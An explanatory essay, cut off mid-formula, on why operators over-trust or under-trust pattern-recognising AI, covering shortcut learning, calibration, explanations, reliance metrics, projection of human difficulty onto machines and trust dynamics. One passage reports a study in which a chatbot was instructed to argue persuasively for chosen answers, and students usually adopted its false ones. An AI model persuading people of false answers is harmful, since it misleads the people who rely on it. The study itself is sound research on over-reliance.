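# Why operators over-trust pattern-recognising AI, and what explanations do about it

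## What a pattern-recognising system computes and what its operator sees

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence means accepting a machine's output when that output is wrong. Researchers mostly study over-reliance on pattern-recognising systems, which use statistical regularities from past examples to map an input, such as an X-ray image or a loan application, to an output, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. The operator is the person who receives the output and decides what to do with it, such as a radiologist with a flagged scan, an analyst with a labelled satellite image or a caseworker with a risk score for a family. In most of these jobs, the human makes the final decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers and policymakers often promote this arrangement as a last line of defence against machine failures, and that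 in experiments people often accept wrong recommendations and override correct ones.

The difficulty is older than machine learning. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes how the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. The review also reports the opposite failure, in which operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Pattern-recognising systems add a complication because no engineer wrote the rules they apply.

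### From labelled scans to a new result

Suppose a hospital wants software that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its developers collect 100,000 old scans and label each one 1 if the radiologist's original report mentioned pneumonia and 0 if it did not. The computer stores each scan as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The developers choose a type of formula, usually a neural network, that turns this list into a single number between 0 and 1. The formula contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values, so its first outputs are useless.

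In each training step, the formula turns a scan into a score, a second formula (the loss) measures how far the score is from the label, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. A common loss for yes-or-no labels is the negative logarithm of the score given to the correct label. For a scan labelled 1, a score of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, and a score of 0.9 gives 0.11. After many passes through the collection, most scores are close to their labels. In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr compare the trained formula to a curve drawn through measured points and used to read off values in between.

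The developers check the formula on a test set of scans that they held back from training. If they are satisfied with the error rate, they install the software, and its parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use. When a new patient's scan arrives, the software computes a score, say 0.83, compares it with a threshold that the developers picked, say 0.5, and displays the word "pneumonia".

The loss in this procedure depends only on the score and the label, not on why the scan deserves that label. Suppose that staff scan the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which prints a small marker in the corner of the image. One scan in five carries the marker. Of these, 60% have the label 1, against 10% of the rest, so 20% of all scans have the label 1. A formula that ignored the image and gave every scan a score of 0.2 would have an average loss of 0.50. A formula that read only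 the marker, and gave a score of 0.6 to scans with it and 0.1 to scans without it, would reduce the loss to 0.39 without using any of the lung. Training therefore pushes the formula to use the marker just as it pushes it to use a cloudy patch in the lung, although the marker is a shortcut, a regularity with no stable link to the disease.

This may do no harm for predictions at the same hospital. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that such systems often don't need to represent causes, because an accurate proxy predicts just as well. But the fitted formula also lacks whatever the examples lack, and Stadelmann and colleagues stress that it still returns an answer for an input far from anything in the training set. A scan of a rare condition that none of the 100,000 patients had will get a score like any other scan.

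### What the score means

A score of 0.83 means what it appears to mean, an 83% chance of pneumonia, only if the system is calibrated. In a calibrated system, about 83% of the scans with scores near 0.83 show the disease. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) gives the example of a poorly calibrated weather model, where it rains on only 70% of the days given a 90% chance of rain. Neural networks are prone to such overconfidence. Their scores obey the axioms of probability, since they lie between 0 and 1 and add up correctly across the possible answers, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) notes that this does not guarantee calibration. In its example of a network that detects vehicles in images, the scores were too close to 0 and 1. Developers can correct this distortion after training, but it can return if conditions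 change.

One such change is in how common the disease is. Suppose the hospital's software flags 90% of the scans with pneumonia and 10% of the scans without it. In an emergency department where 30 patients in 100 have pneumonia, it flags 27 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70, so 79% of its flags are right. Among 1,000 outpatients, 20 of whom have pneumonia, it flags 18 of the 20 and 98 of the other 980, so only 16% of its flags are right. The software uses the same formula and shows the operator the same word in both places.

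Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, argue that a radiology score has little meaning by itself. Manufacturers use their own scales (one mammography product runs from 1 to 10, another gives percentages), and a software update can change what a given score means. They give the example of a breast-cancer score between 0 and 1 where 98% of examinations at 0.2 or above are normal, while 0.24% of those below 0.2 contain a cancer. A radiologist who knew those two figures could use the score, but without them she would know only that a higher score means a higher risk.

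A system can order cases well and still flag them poorly. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, built a real counterpart of the invented system. They trained two neural networks on chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with labels mined from radiology reports, and tested them at the NIH, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were false positives. Some of the apparent errors at the NIH may be errors in the mined labels, but panels of radiologists set the reference labels at Stanford and in Hanoi, and 47% to 63% of the flags there were still false positives.

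The thresholds did not transfer well between sites. One of the networks flagged 42% of the true cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but less than 1% at Stanford. A randomly chosen Stanford scan with edema still had a more than 82% chance of scoring higher than one without. The scores were in roughly the right order, but almost all the scans with edema scored below the cut-off.

### What reaches the operator

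A radiologist sees very little of what the system computes. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial product that features in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, returns a map of suspicious areas and a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings. The software was trained on 262,445 chest X-rays, all from adults. It returns the same kind of map and the same scale of scores for a child, and the radiologist can't tell from either that the training set contained no children.

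Some products also show only part of the score range. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* examined a tool in routine hospital use whose manufacturer had fixed the cut-off at 50 on a scale of 1 to 100. The investigators had no access to scores of 50 or below, so they saw a finding that scored 49 and one that scored 3 only as negative. Operators don't see the computation either, though seeing millions of multiplications would help them little.

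In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists said the map and the confidence level were the most essential things to display. Some also wanted reasons, and one said, "I'd trust it more if it could explain how it got to its answer."

Developers try to meet that wish with explanations, many of which they produce by running a second algorithm on the finished system. The main types differ in what they show the operator.

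A feature attribution gives each input a share of the result. If the hospital's software also read patient records, the attribution might start from a baseline score of 0.20, add 0.35 for fever and 0.15 for an age of 78, subtract 0.10 for normal blood oxygen, and arrive at 0.60. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) reproduces a display like this from SHAP, a widely used attribution method.

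For images, the same idea takes the form of a heat map, or saliency map, which is a coloured overlay on the image. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes the overlay as marking the regions that contribute most to the abnormality score. For the patient with the score of 0.83, it might show a red patch over the lower left lung.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. Martens and colleagues give the example of a rejected borrower who learns that the bank's system would have approved the loan if the borrower's income had been above $3,000. An explanation by similar cases instead retrieves past examples, such as the three training scans most similar to the new one, each with its label.

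The last form is a written rationale of a few sentences in ordinary language. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.1 judge from photographs and specifications whether a used car's price was reasonable, and write a short text supporting its verdict.

Any of these explanations can be unfaithful, meaning wrong about what produced the output. Even a faithful one explains only the system's output and doesn't establish the facts of the case. Martens and colleagues note that why a system denied someone credit is a different question from why that person is not creditworthy.

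### Accepting and rejecting

The radiologist now accepts or rejects the output, which is either right or wrong. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, under-reliance is rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, case by case. Here are invented counts for 100 scans, 80 of which the software got right.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
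|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 68 (appropriate) | 12 (under-reliance) | 80 |
| Machine wrong | 12 (over-reliance) | 8 (appropriate) | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the operator accepted, 12 of 20, or 60%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that she rejected, 12 of 80, or 15%. Because there are only two possible answers, she is correct whenever she rejects a wrong output. She therefore makes 76 correct decisions out of 100, 68 by accepting right outputs and 8 by rejecting wrong ones.

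The software alone would have had 80. This follows from a simple identity in the framework of Schoeffer and colleagues. The machine's accuracy is the sum of correct acceptances and mistaken rejections, the final accuracy is the sum of correct acceptances and correct rejections, and the difference between the two is therefore

final accuracy − machine accuracy = correct rejections − mistaken rejections = 8 − 12 = −4.

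The radiologist's 76% accuracy shows some ability to tell good outputs from bad. If she had accepted 80% of the outputs at random, she would have kept 64 of the right ones and rejected 4 of the wrong ones, for 68 correct decisions. But to do better than the machine, she must correct more wrong outputs than she wrongly rejects right ones, and a machine that is right four times in five gives her many more right outputs to reject. She could raise her accuracy to 80% by accepting everything, but her over-reliance rate would then be 100%. Final accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an operator catches errors.

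The overall acceptance rate can also mislead. By Schoeffer and colleagues' aggregate measure, an operator over-relies if she accepts a larger share of outputs than the system gets right, and under-relies if she accepts a smaller share. The radiologist accepted 80% of the outputs of a system that is right 80% of the time, so by this measure she did neither, but 24 of her decisions were wrong.

Real participants can do worse than she did. In the used-car experiment of Mishra and colleagues, with 240 people, the machine's verdict was right on 75% of trials. Participants who saw only the verdict followed it on 67.8% of the trials where it was right and overrode it on 43.8% of those where it was wrong. Their under-reliance rate was therefore about 32% and their over-reliance rate about 56%. They decided correctly on 61.8% of trials, well below the machine's 75%.

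Percentages from different experiments do not always measure the same thing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies. Ten classify decisions as in the table above. Another ten record the operator's own answer first and examine cases where it differs from the machine's. The remaining two measure how much the machine's influence helped or harmed the decision. A radiologist who made the same mistake as the machine before seeing its answer counts as over-relying under the first method but is excluded under the second.

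### Trust and reliance

These figures describe reliance, which is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and that intention leads to action if circumstances allow. A mismatch can arise at the start of this sequence, when someone's trust exceeds what the machine can do (overtrust) or falls short of it (distrust).

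Trust also does not always determine whether operators rely on a system. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it, or decide that using it isn't worth the effort. A radiologist with 60 scans left at the end of a shift may accept outputs that she has little faith in. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision.

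Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by counting decisions on cases where they know the right answer. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 collected some kind of subjective rating alongside the counts. The ratings cannot replace the counts. A person may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them, and it can agree with them when both are wrong.

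## Why operators assume the machine reasons as they do

A radiologist who starts using the pneumonia software has to decide how much to trust it before she has seen much of its work. In Lee and See's account, trust starts from beliefs about the machine. She will form hers from a handful of cases, and will probably infer the rest of its abilities as she would a new colleague's. If the software finds a faint shadow that a junior doctor would have missed, she will expect it to find the obvious ones too. This is human projection, the assumption that what people find hard, easy or similar is also hard, easy or similar for the machine.

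### Judging ability from a few answers

A person's performance on one task is a good guide to how they will do on related tasks. A teacher who sees a new pupil solve an equation with two unknowns can assume that the pupil can add fractions, because nearly everyone who can do the first can do the second. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this reasoning the ability model. It assumes that each agent has a single level of ability in a field such as mathematics, and that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. It also assumes that success on a hard task is better evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy task is better evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. The makers of standardised school tests use models of this kind to score pupils.

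Suppose a strong agent solves 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak agent solves 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. An observer thinks a new agent is equally likely to be either. Seeing it succeed on one hard task raises the probability that it is strong from 50% to 86%, while seeing it succeed on one easy task raises the probability only to 58%. Seeing it fail one easy task lowers the probability from 50% to 14%, and the success rate the observer expects on hard tasks falls from 35% to 17%.

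These inferences are sound for any agent that finds the same tasks hard as people do. They go wrong when the observer applies human difficulty to a machine that doesn't. Dreyfuss and Raux write the observer's belief as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine,

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. If 80% of people fail a task and the machine fails it 20% of the time, an observer with a λ of 0.5 will treat it as a task that the machine fails half the time.

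### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test whether ChatGPT struggles with the same problems as people, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured human difficulty as the share of adult online participants who got a problem wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered each problem once. It got 82% right, against 67% for people, but it failed roughly one problem in five at every level of human difficulty, including problems that almost every adult solved. Human difficulty explained 0.2% of the variation in its results.

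Two groups then predicted these results for a small payment. One group of 222 people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen participant had solved a given problem, and another of 911 estimated the chance that ChatGPT had. Everyone tried the problems first, so they knew how hard the problems were, but the instructions never mentioned difficulty.

On average the second group was nearly right, expecting ChatGPT to solve 80% of the problems. But they expected it to solve about 90% of the problems people find easiest and 65% of those people find hardest, when its true success rate hardly changed with difficulty. They therefore trusted it too much on the easy problems and too little on the hard ones. Asking them only how good ChatGPT was at mathematics would not have revealed these errors.

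Participants' expectations of ChatGPT fell by 0.32 percentage points for each point of human difficulty, about half the drop for human test-takers (0.66). They may have only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux think part of the difference arises because people believe machines are better at mathematics in general. Among the tenth of participants most optimistic about other people, the drop for human test-takers was 0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

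In the next step, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and estimated again. A success raised their estimate more if the problem they saw was hard for people, and a failure lowered it more if the problem was easy. By the regression estimates, a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. For failures, the difference was about 5 points. ChatGPT's results were unrelated to how hard the problems were for people, so neither difference was justified.

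### Whether newer models fail where people do

ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old model, and Dreyfuss and Raux did not claim that its pattern of errors holds for AI in general. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. Within one kind of task, how hard people find a problem often predicts newer models' errors to some degree, but across different kinds of task, the models can do worse on the ones people find easier.

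People and models match most closely in abductive reasoning, which means choosing the most likely explanation for a set of facts. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 such items and found a correlation of 0.67 between their accuracies. People were right 49% of the time on items that at least three-quarters of the models failed, and 85% of the time on items that at least three-quarters solved. A radiologist who expected a system like this to fail on the cases she finds difficult would predict its failures fairly well.

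In mathematics, the link between human and model difficulty is weaker. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.35 and 0.54 on two sets of problems. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a better measure of human difficulty than most, the error rates of hundreds of thousands of candidates on 339 problems from the Korean college entrance exam. These rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy from problem to problem when the models answered at once, and 18% when they reasoned at length first. Extra reasoning sometimes hurt on the easier problems, where one model got 11 of 204 wrong that it had solved without it. Park and colleagues also found that models with nearly equal scores could fail at opposite ends of the human scale, so an operator can't tell from a good score whether her model tends to fail on problems people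 find easy or on ones they find hard.

*The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on the Dutch word puzzles that people did better on, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed. On deliberately obscured code, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found correlations with human accuracy of 0.30 to 0.47 for small reasoning models, but close to zero for models specialised in coding or in following instructions.

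A kind of task that is hard for people can be easy for a model. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text models generated while reasoning. Within a family of puzzles, such as mazes, the two measures rose together, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all the puzzles, the correlation was negative, because arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for models and easier than average for people.

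Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found the same with 18 recent models and a set of elementary problems. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest categories, but people found them very easy. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The researchers kept only problems that at least one model had failed, and the human and model figures come from different selections of those problems. The comparison is therefore reliable for the order of the categories but not for the size of the gaps.

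They also gave each problem in four versions that differed only in details such as names or layout. Among the 12 best models, failure on one version did little to predict failure on the others, and in most sets with any failure, the model had trouble with only one of the four. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right in 97.8% of attempts, but a person who has seen one of its rare errors still can't easily predict where the next will be. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) builds an economic model around this problem, in which a system's value depends on both its average quality and whether users can find the regions where it is reliable.

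These figures all come from language models and don't apply to chest X-ray software, but the cause of the mismatch does. In the hypothetical hospital, a marker in the corner of a scan makes the case easier for the software but doesn't help the radiologist.

### Why a more capable model can do worse

Operators often choose which cases to give a system, and assuming that it reasons as they do distorts that choice. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make this choice by asking participants to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and tests of reasoning.

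For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to the first did not change people's expectations about the second. When their expectations did change, the pattern was regular enough that Vafa and colleagues could train a small language model, BERT, to predict when it would happen. They use the term "human generalisation function" for the rule that takes people from an observed answer to a new expectation.

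A simple example illustrates their main argument. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and no other questions. Model B also answers every arithmetic question correctly, and every question on calculus with several variables, but fails on calculus with one variable. B is at least as good as A on every question. A user who tries A soon learns that it can do only arithmetic, uses it only for that, and gets no wrong answers. When the user sees B solve the advanced calculus, they assume it can do the simpler kind and give it all three kinds of question. If they ask equal numbers of each, a third of B's answers are wrong.

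A standard test gives both models the same questions, so B will always score higher. In use, the questions depend on what people believe about the model. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the share of question x among those that people give to model f, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A better model has a higher t on more questions, but it can also change h for the worse.

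They then scored eight real models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers, for users who require different levels of confidence before relying on a model. Three of the eight show the pattern (higher scores are better).

| Confidence the user demands | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
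| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at 50% and the worst at 99%. The 99% row represents work where mistakes are very serious, so the score gives doubt about a wrong answer 99 times the weight of confidence in a right one. GPT-4 gave people more reason for confidence, and they extended some of that confidence to questions it got wrong. However, the differences in the 99% row are small, and the expectations behind them are BERT's estimates of what people would think. The example of A and B supports the argument better than the table does.

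Some of the survey's actual cases closely resemble the example. In one, people who saw Llama-2 correctly work out how much of an extra $100 a household would spend became more confident that it could do a basic calculation, but it got the calculation wrong.

### Where the habit comes from

People treated computers this way long before computers were good at conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which he described in 1966, looked for keywords in a typed sentence and used fixed rules to turn the sentence into a reply. If a user typed "I am unhappy", it could ask how long they had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it gave a stock reply, such as asking the user to go on. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalls that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the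 room so that she could have privacy.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a version of this habit. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he says we can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or from the beliefs and desires that a rational agent in its place would have. Only the last is practical against a chess computer. A player cannot trace its circuits but can assume that it wants to win and will take an undefended queen. Dennett justifies talking of beliefs and desires by the success of such predictions. People who project their own reasoning onto a machine also assume that it has human strengths and weaknesses, not just rationality. An operator may correctly predict that the software will "try" to label scans accurately but misjudge which ones it will mislabel.

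*On Seeing Human* (2007), by Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, proposes three factors that determine when people are most likely to attribute human traits to nonhuman things. The first is what comes to mind most easily. People know a great deal about being human and little about how most other things work inside, so they reason from the human case and correct it as they learn more. The second is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, which is stronger when something behaves unpredictably and a mistake would have serious consequences. The third is the need for company. Loneliness may explain attachment to a chatbot, but the first two factors fully apply to a radiologist using new software, because she knows little about how it works and needs to predict what it will do.

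*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) found no sign, in a related setting, that experience with AI corrects this assumption. Participants made a series of economic choices about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, and were then paid for predicting what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had, about as strongly as they did when predicting other people's choices. Participants with more experience of AI predicted no more accurately. But this was general experience with AI products, and a radiologist who learns the correct diagnosis after each flag gets much better feedback.

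### Names, verbs and the black box

Another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux included feedback of that kind. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had solved it. People solved 78% of the half with a blue border and 23% of the half with a green border, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, each participant made a single choice for ten more problems of each colour. Someone who gave the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI could expect 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving the AI everything and 10.1 for giving it nothing.

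Fifty-nine people worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name and a human-like logo, whose sample answers appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. Their instructions described what Morgan did in active verbs. Another 58 people worked with a "black box", and their instructions used the passive voice and avoided any reference to humans. After 60 rounds of feedback, 34% of the first group gave everything to Morgan, while 15% of the second group gave everything to the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black box group.

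The ability model explains why feedback did not correct the first group. Suppose a participant who projects fully sends Morgan only the green problems. Morgan beats people on these, so the participant concludes that it has more ability than people and must also beat them on the easier blue problems, and he hands those over too. Morgan's mediocre results on blue may not change his mind, because he judges it by a single level of ability, and its average across both sets still looks good. By the same logic, a participant who starts with a low opinion of the AI and gives it nothing will never see the evidence that could raise that opinion. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that for someone who projects fully, splitting the work is never a stable outcome, even when it is the best one.

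The result has some weak points, including small groups. People in an earlier sample of 309 also gave everything to the black box less often than to Morgan, but they did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux, who labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample, think many people in the first had misjudged which colour of problem was harder for people. The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI from the start, but this accounts for little of the difference, since a gap of about 20 percentage points remained after Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for it.

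This experiment changed the name, logo, typing effect and grammar together, so it can't show the effect of a single verb. But everyday descriptions of pattern-recognising systems suggest much the same thing as Morgan did. A brochure might say that the software "recognises" pneumonia. A doctor who recognises pneumonia would not change her diagnosis because someone had cropped a marker out of the corner of the image. The word may lead readers to expect the same of the software, even though its formula may depend on the marker.

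An analyst who recognises a missile launcher in a satellite image knows what launchers are for, expects to find one near a road it can use, and considers whether it is a decoy if the shadow looks odd. Software that labels the image "launcher" has only compared a score with a threshold. If the briefing says that the system "recognised a launcher", the commander may assume that the system has made the same checks as an analyst would. Saying "the launcher score was 0.91 and the cut-off is 0.80" would avoid implying this, but few people would keep talking like that for long. Written rationales can strengthen the impression that the system made those checks.

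### When the machine makes an unhuman mistake

Projection can also make people trust a machine too little. On the hardest problems in the first mathematics experiment, participants expected 65% from an AI that scored around 80%. A foolish-looking mistake can reduce trust further because, under the ability model, it is strong evidence of low ability.

Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a parent's question with a stock of prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match. People have checked all the answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to put the seat, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

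The researchers picked five pairs of failures from real conversations. Both failures in a pair were answers to the same question, and other parents had rated them equally useless, but one misunderstanding seemed much more reasonable than the other. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful answers from the chatbot, Dewey, followed by two failures, either both reasonable or both unreasonable. Parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the unreasonable failures than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. At the end, 39% of the parents who saw unreasonable failures asked for a link to Dewey rather than to a list of articles, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second had used it, though these percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

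Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who turned away probably missed useful answers. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a bizarre match is a much weaker sign of poor quality in a program like this than in a human adviser. That is plausible, but they compared errors from a single chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether better chatbots make fewer bizarre mistakes.

Other evidence suggests that people give errors a lot of weight. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, the predicted chance that people would revise their beliefs was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites 2015 experiments in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

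Projection can make operators trust a machine too much or too little. An operator who has seen it succeed at a difficult task will expect too much of it on simple ones, and one who has seen it fail at a simple task may reject it where it would help most. Dreyfuss and Raux show in an extension of their model that both errors can occur as a technology improves, with organisations first adopting it too late and then using it even for tasks that people still do better.

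They also decline to call projection a bias. An operator with a new system has little else to go on, and they derive λ from exactly this lack of information. Suppose she starts from human difficulty as her best guess and receives some rough information about what the machine finds hard. Then the best weight for the human guess is

λ = noise / (noise + spread),

where noise is the variance of the error in her information, and spread is the variance she expects in how far machine difficulty strays from human difficulty. If the two are equal, λ is 0.5. If she knows nothing about the machine, the noise is unlimited and she should project completely.

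Operators who don't assume the machine reasons as they do must keep a separate record of its performance for every type of case. For software that reports ten findings in five groups of patients, a radiologist would need 50 records. At 20 cases per record, she would need 1,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses before she could rely on any of them. Assuming the software reasons as she does lets her judge it on the first day. That judgement would often be good on tasks like the abductive reasoning items, but with a model that deduces well and counts badly, it would lead her to check the wrong cases.

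## How a good record raises trust above what it supports

After some months with the pneumonia software, the radiologist can judge it by its record instead of first impressions. Suppose she has followed up 500 of its outputs and all were right. This is good evidence, but it supports much more trust in the software for some patients than for others.

### What 500 correct outputs prove

If the cases are independent and come from the same mix of patients, software with an error rate of p has a (1 − p)^500 chance of producing 500 correct outputs in a row. Statisticians conventionally rule out only error rates that would give such a record less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^500 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.006, so with 95% confidence the software is wrong on at most about 0.6% of cases.

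This limit applies to the average over all patients. Suppose 1% of them have had part of a lung removed, which changes how a scan looks. The radiologist has seen about five such patients. Solving (1 − p)^5 = 0.05 gives p = 0.45, so for these patients her record is compatible with an error rate of up to about 45%. A 45% error rate on 1% of patients adds only 0.45 percentage points to the average, so both limits can hold.

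| Correct outputs in a row | Highest error rate compatible with them (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

The software may be as good on the surgery patients as on everyone else, but five cases are too few to tell. To get the upper limit on the error rate for these patients down to 0.6%, the radiologist would need 500 of them, and so about 50,000 patients in all. If she moved to a ward where a fifth of the patients had had this surgery, an overall error rate of 9% there would be consistent with everything she had seen. And if a condition affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that her 500 cases included nobody who had it.

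People tend to judge the software by a single level of ability. An operator who does so won't divide the record this way and will expect the same success with any patient.

Much shorter records can have a strong effect. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave 123 students 30 hard questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then had them discuss five of the questions with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.5, to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer they had chosen. After each conversation, the student saw the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always argued against the student's original answer. Students switched to its answer 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61%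 if it had been wrong in all four. When a chatbot with a perfect record argued for a false answer, 23 of 24 students accepted it.

Four successes are compatible with an error rate of up to 53%, so the record alone could not justify that. But the record was not the only influence. Each student had been very unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even when the chatbot had been wrong all four times, 61% of students followed it, which shows how much its arguments could sway them without a good record.

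### How trust changes from case to case

The psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray (1992), in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, modelled how trust rises and falls. People in their experiment ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, chose between manual and automatic control, and rated their trust after each run. In some runs, a pump developed a fault. In simplified form, the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings is

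trust now = a × trust before + b × performance now − c × fault now.

The full version also includes the performance and faults of the previous run. Because trust depends partly on its previous level, it changes gradually. With invented weights of 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 15 for c, and with trust and performance on a scale from 0 to 100, trust settles at 90 if performance stays at 90. One fault lowers it to 75, and over the next three runs it recovers to 81, 85 and 87. If performance instead falls to 50 without any visible fault, trust falls to 74, 64 and 59 over three runs. Throughout those runs, the operator trusts the system more than its current performance supports.

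The equation has no term for the type of case, so a month of routine scans raises trust in the software for every patient, including those who have had lung surgery. Lee and Moray (1994) later added the operator's self-confidence, and found that people tended to use the automatic controller when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves.

Trust in a machine often starts high. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), people looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. They at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had told them why it might go wrong. That explanation restored trust and reliance even where the aid did not deserve them. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so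 they easily notice and remember a machine's errors.

Jones and colleagues found that their students' trust in the chatbot was high from the first conversation, and that students lost it only when they learned the chatbot had been wrong. The researchers had expected students to distrust the chatbot until it had built up a record. When an operator's trust starts this high, a good record may mostly preserve it.

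How quickly people then learn from a machine's results is the subject of Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about photographs. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel items and 90% of the photograph items. After each item, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right. The researchers compared the changes in these estimates with Bayes' rule, which in this setting gives

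change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t),

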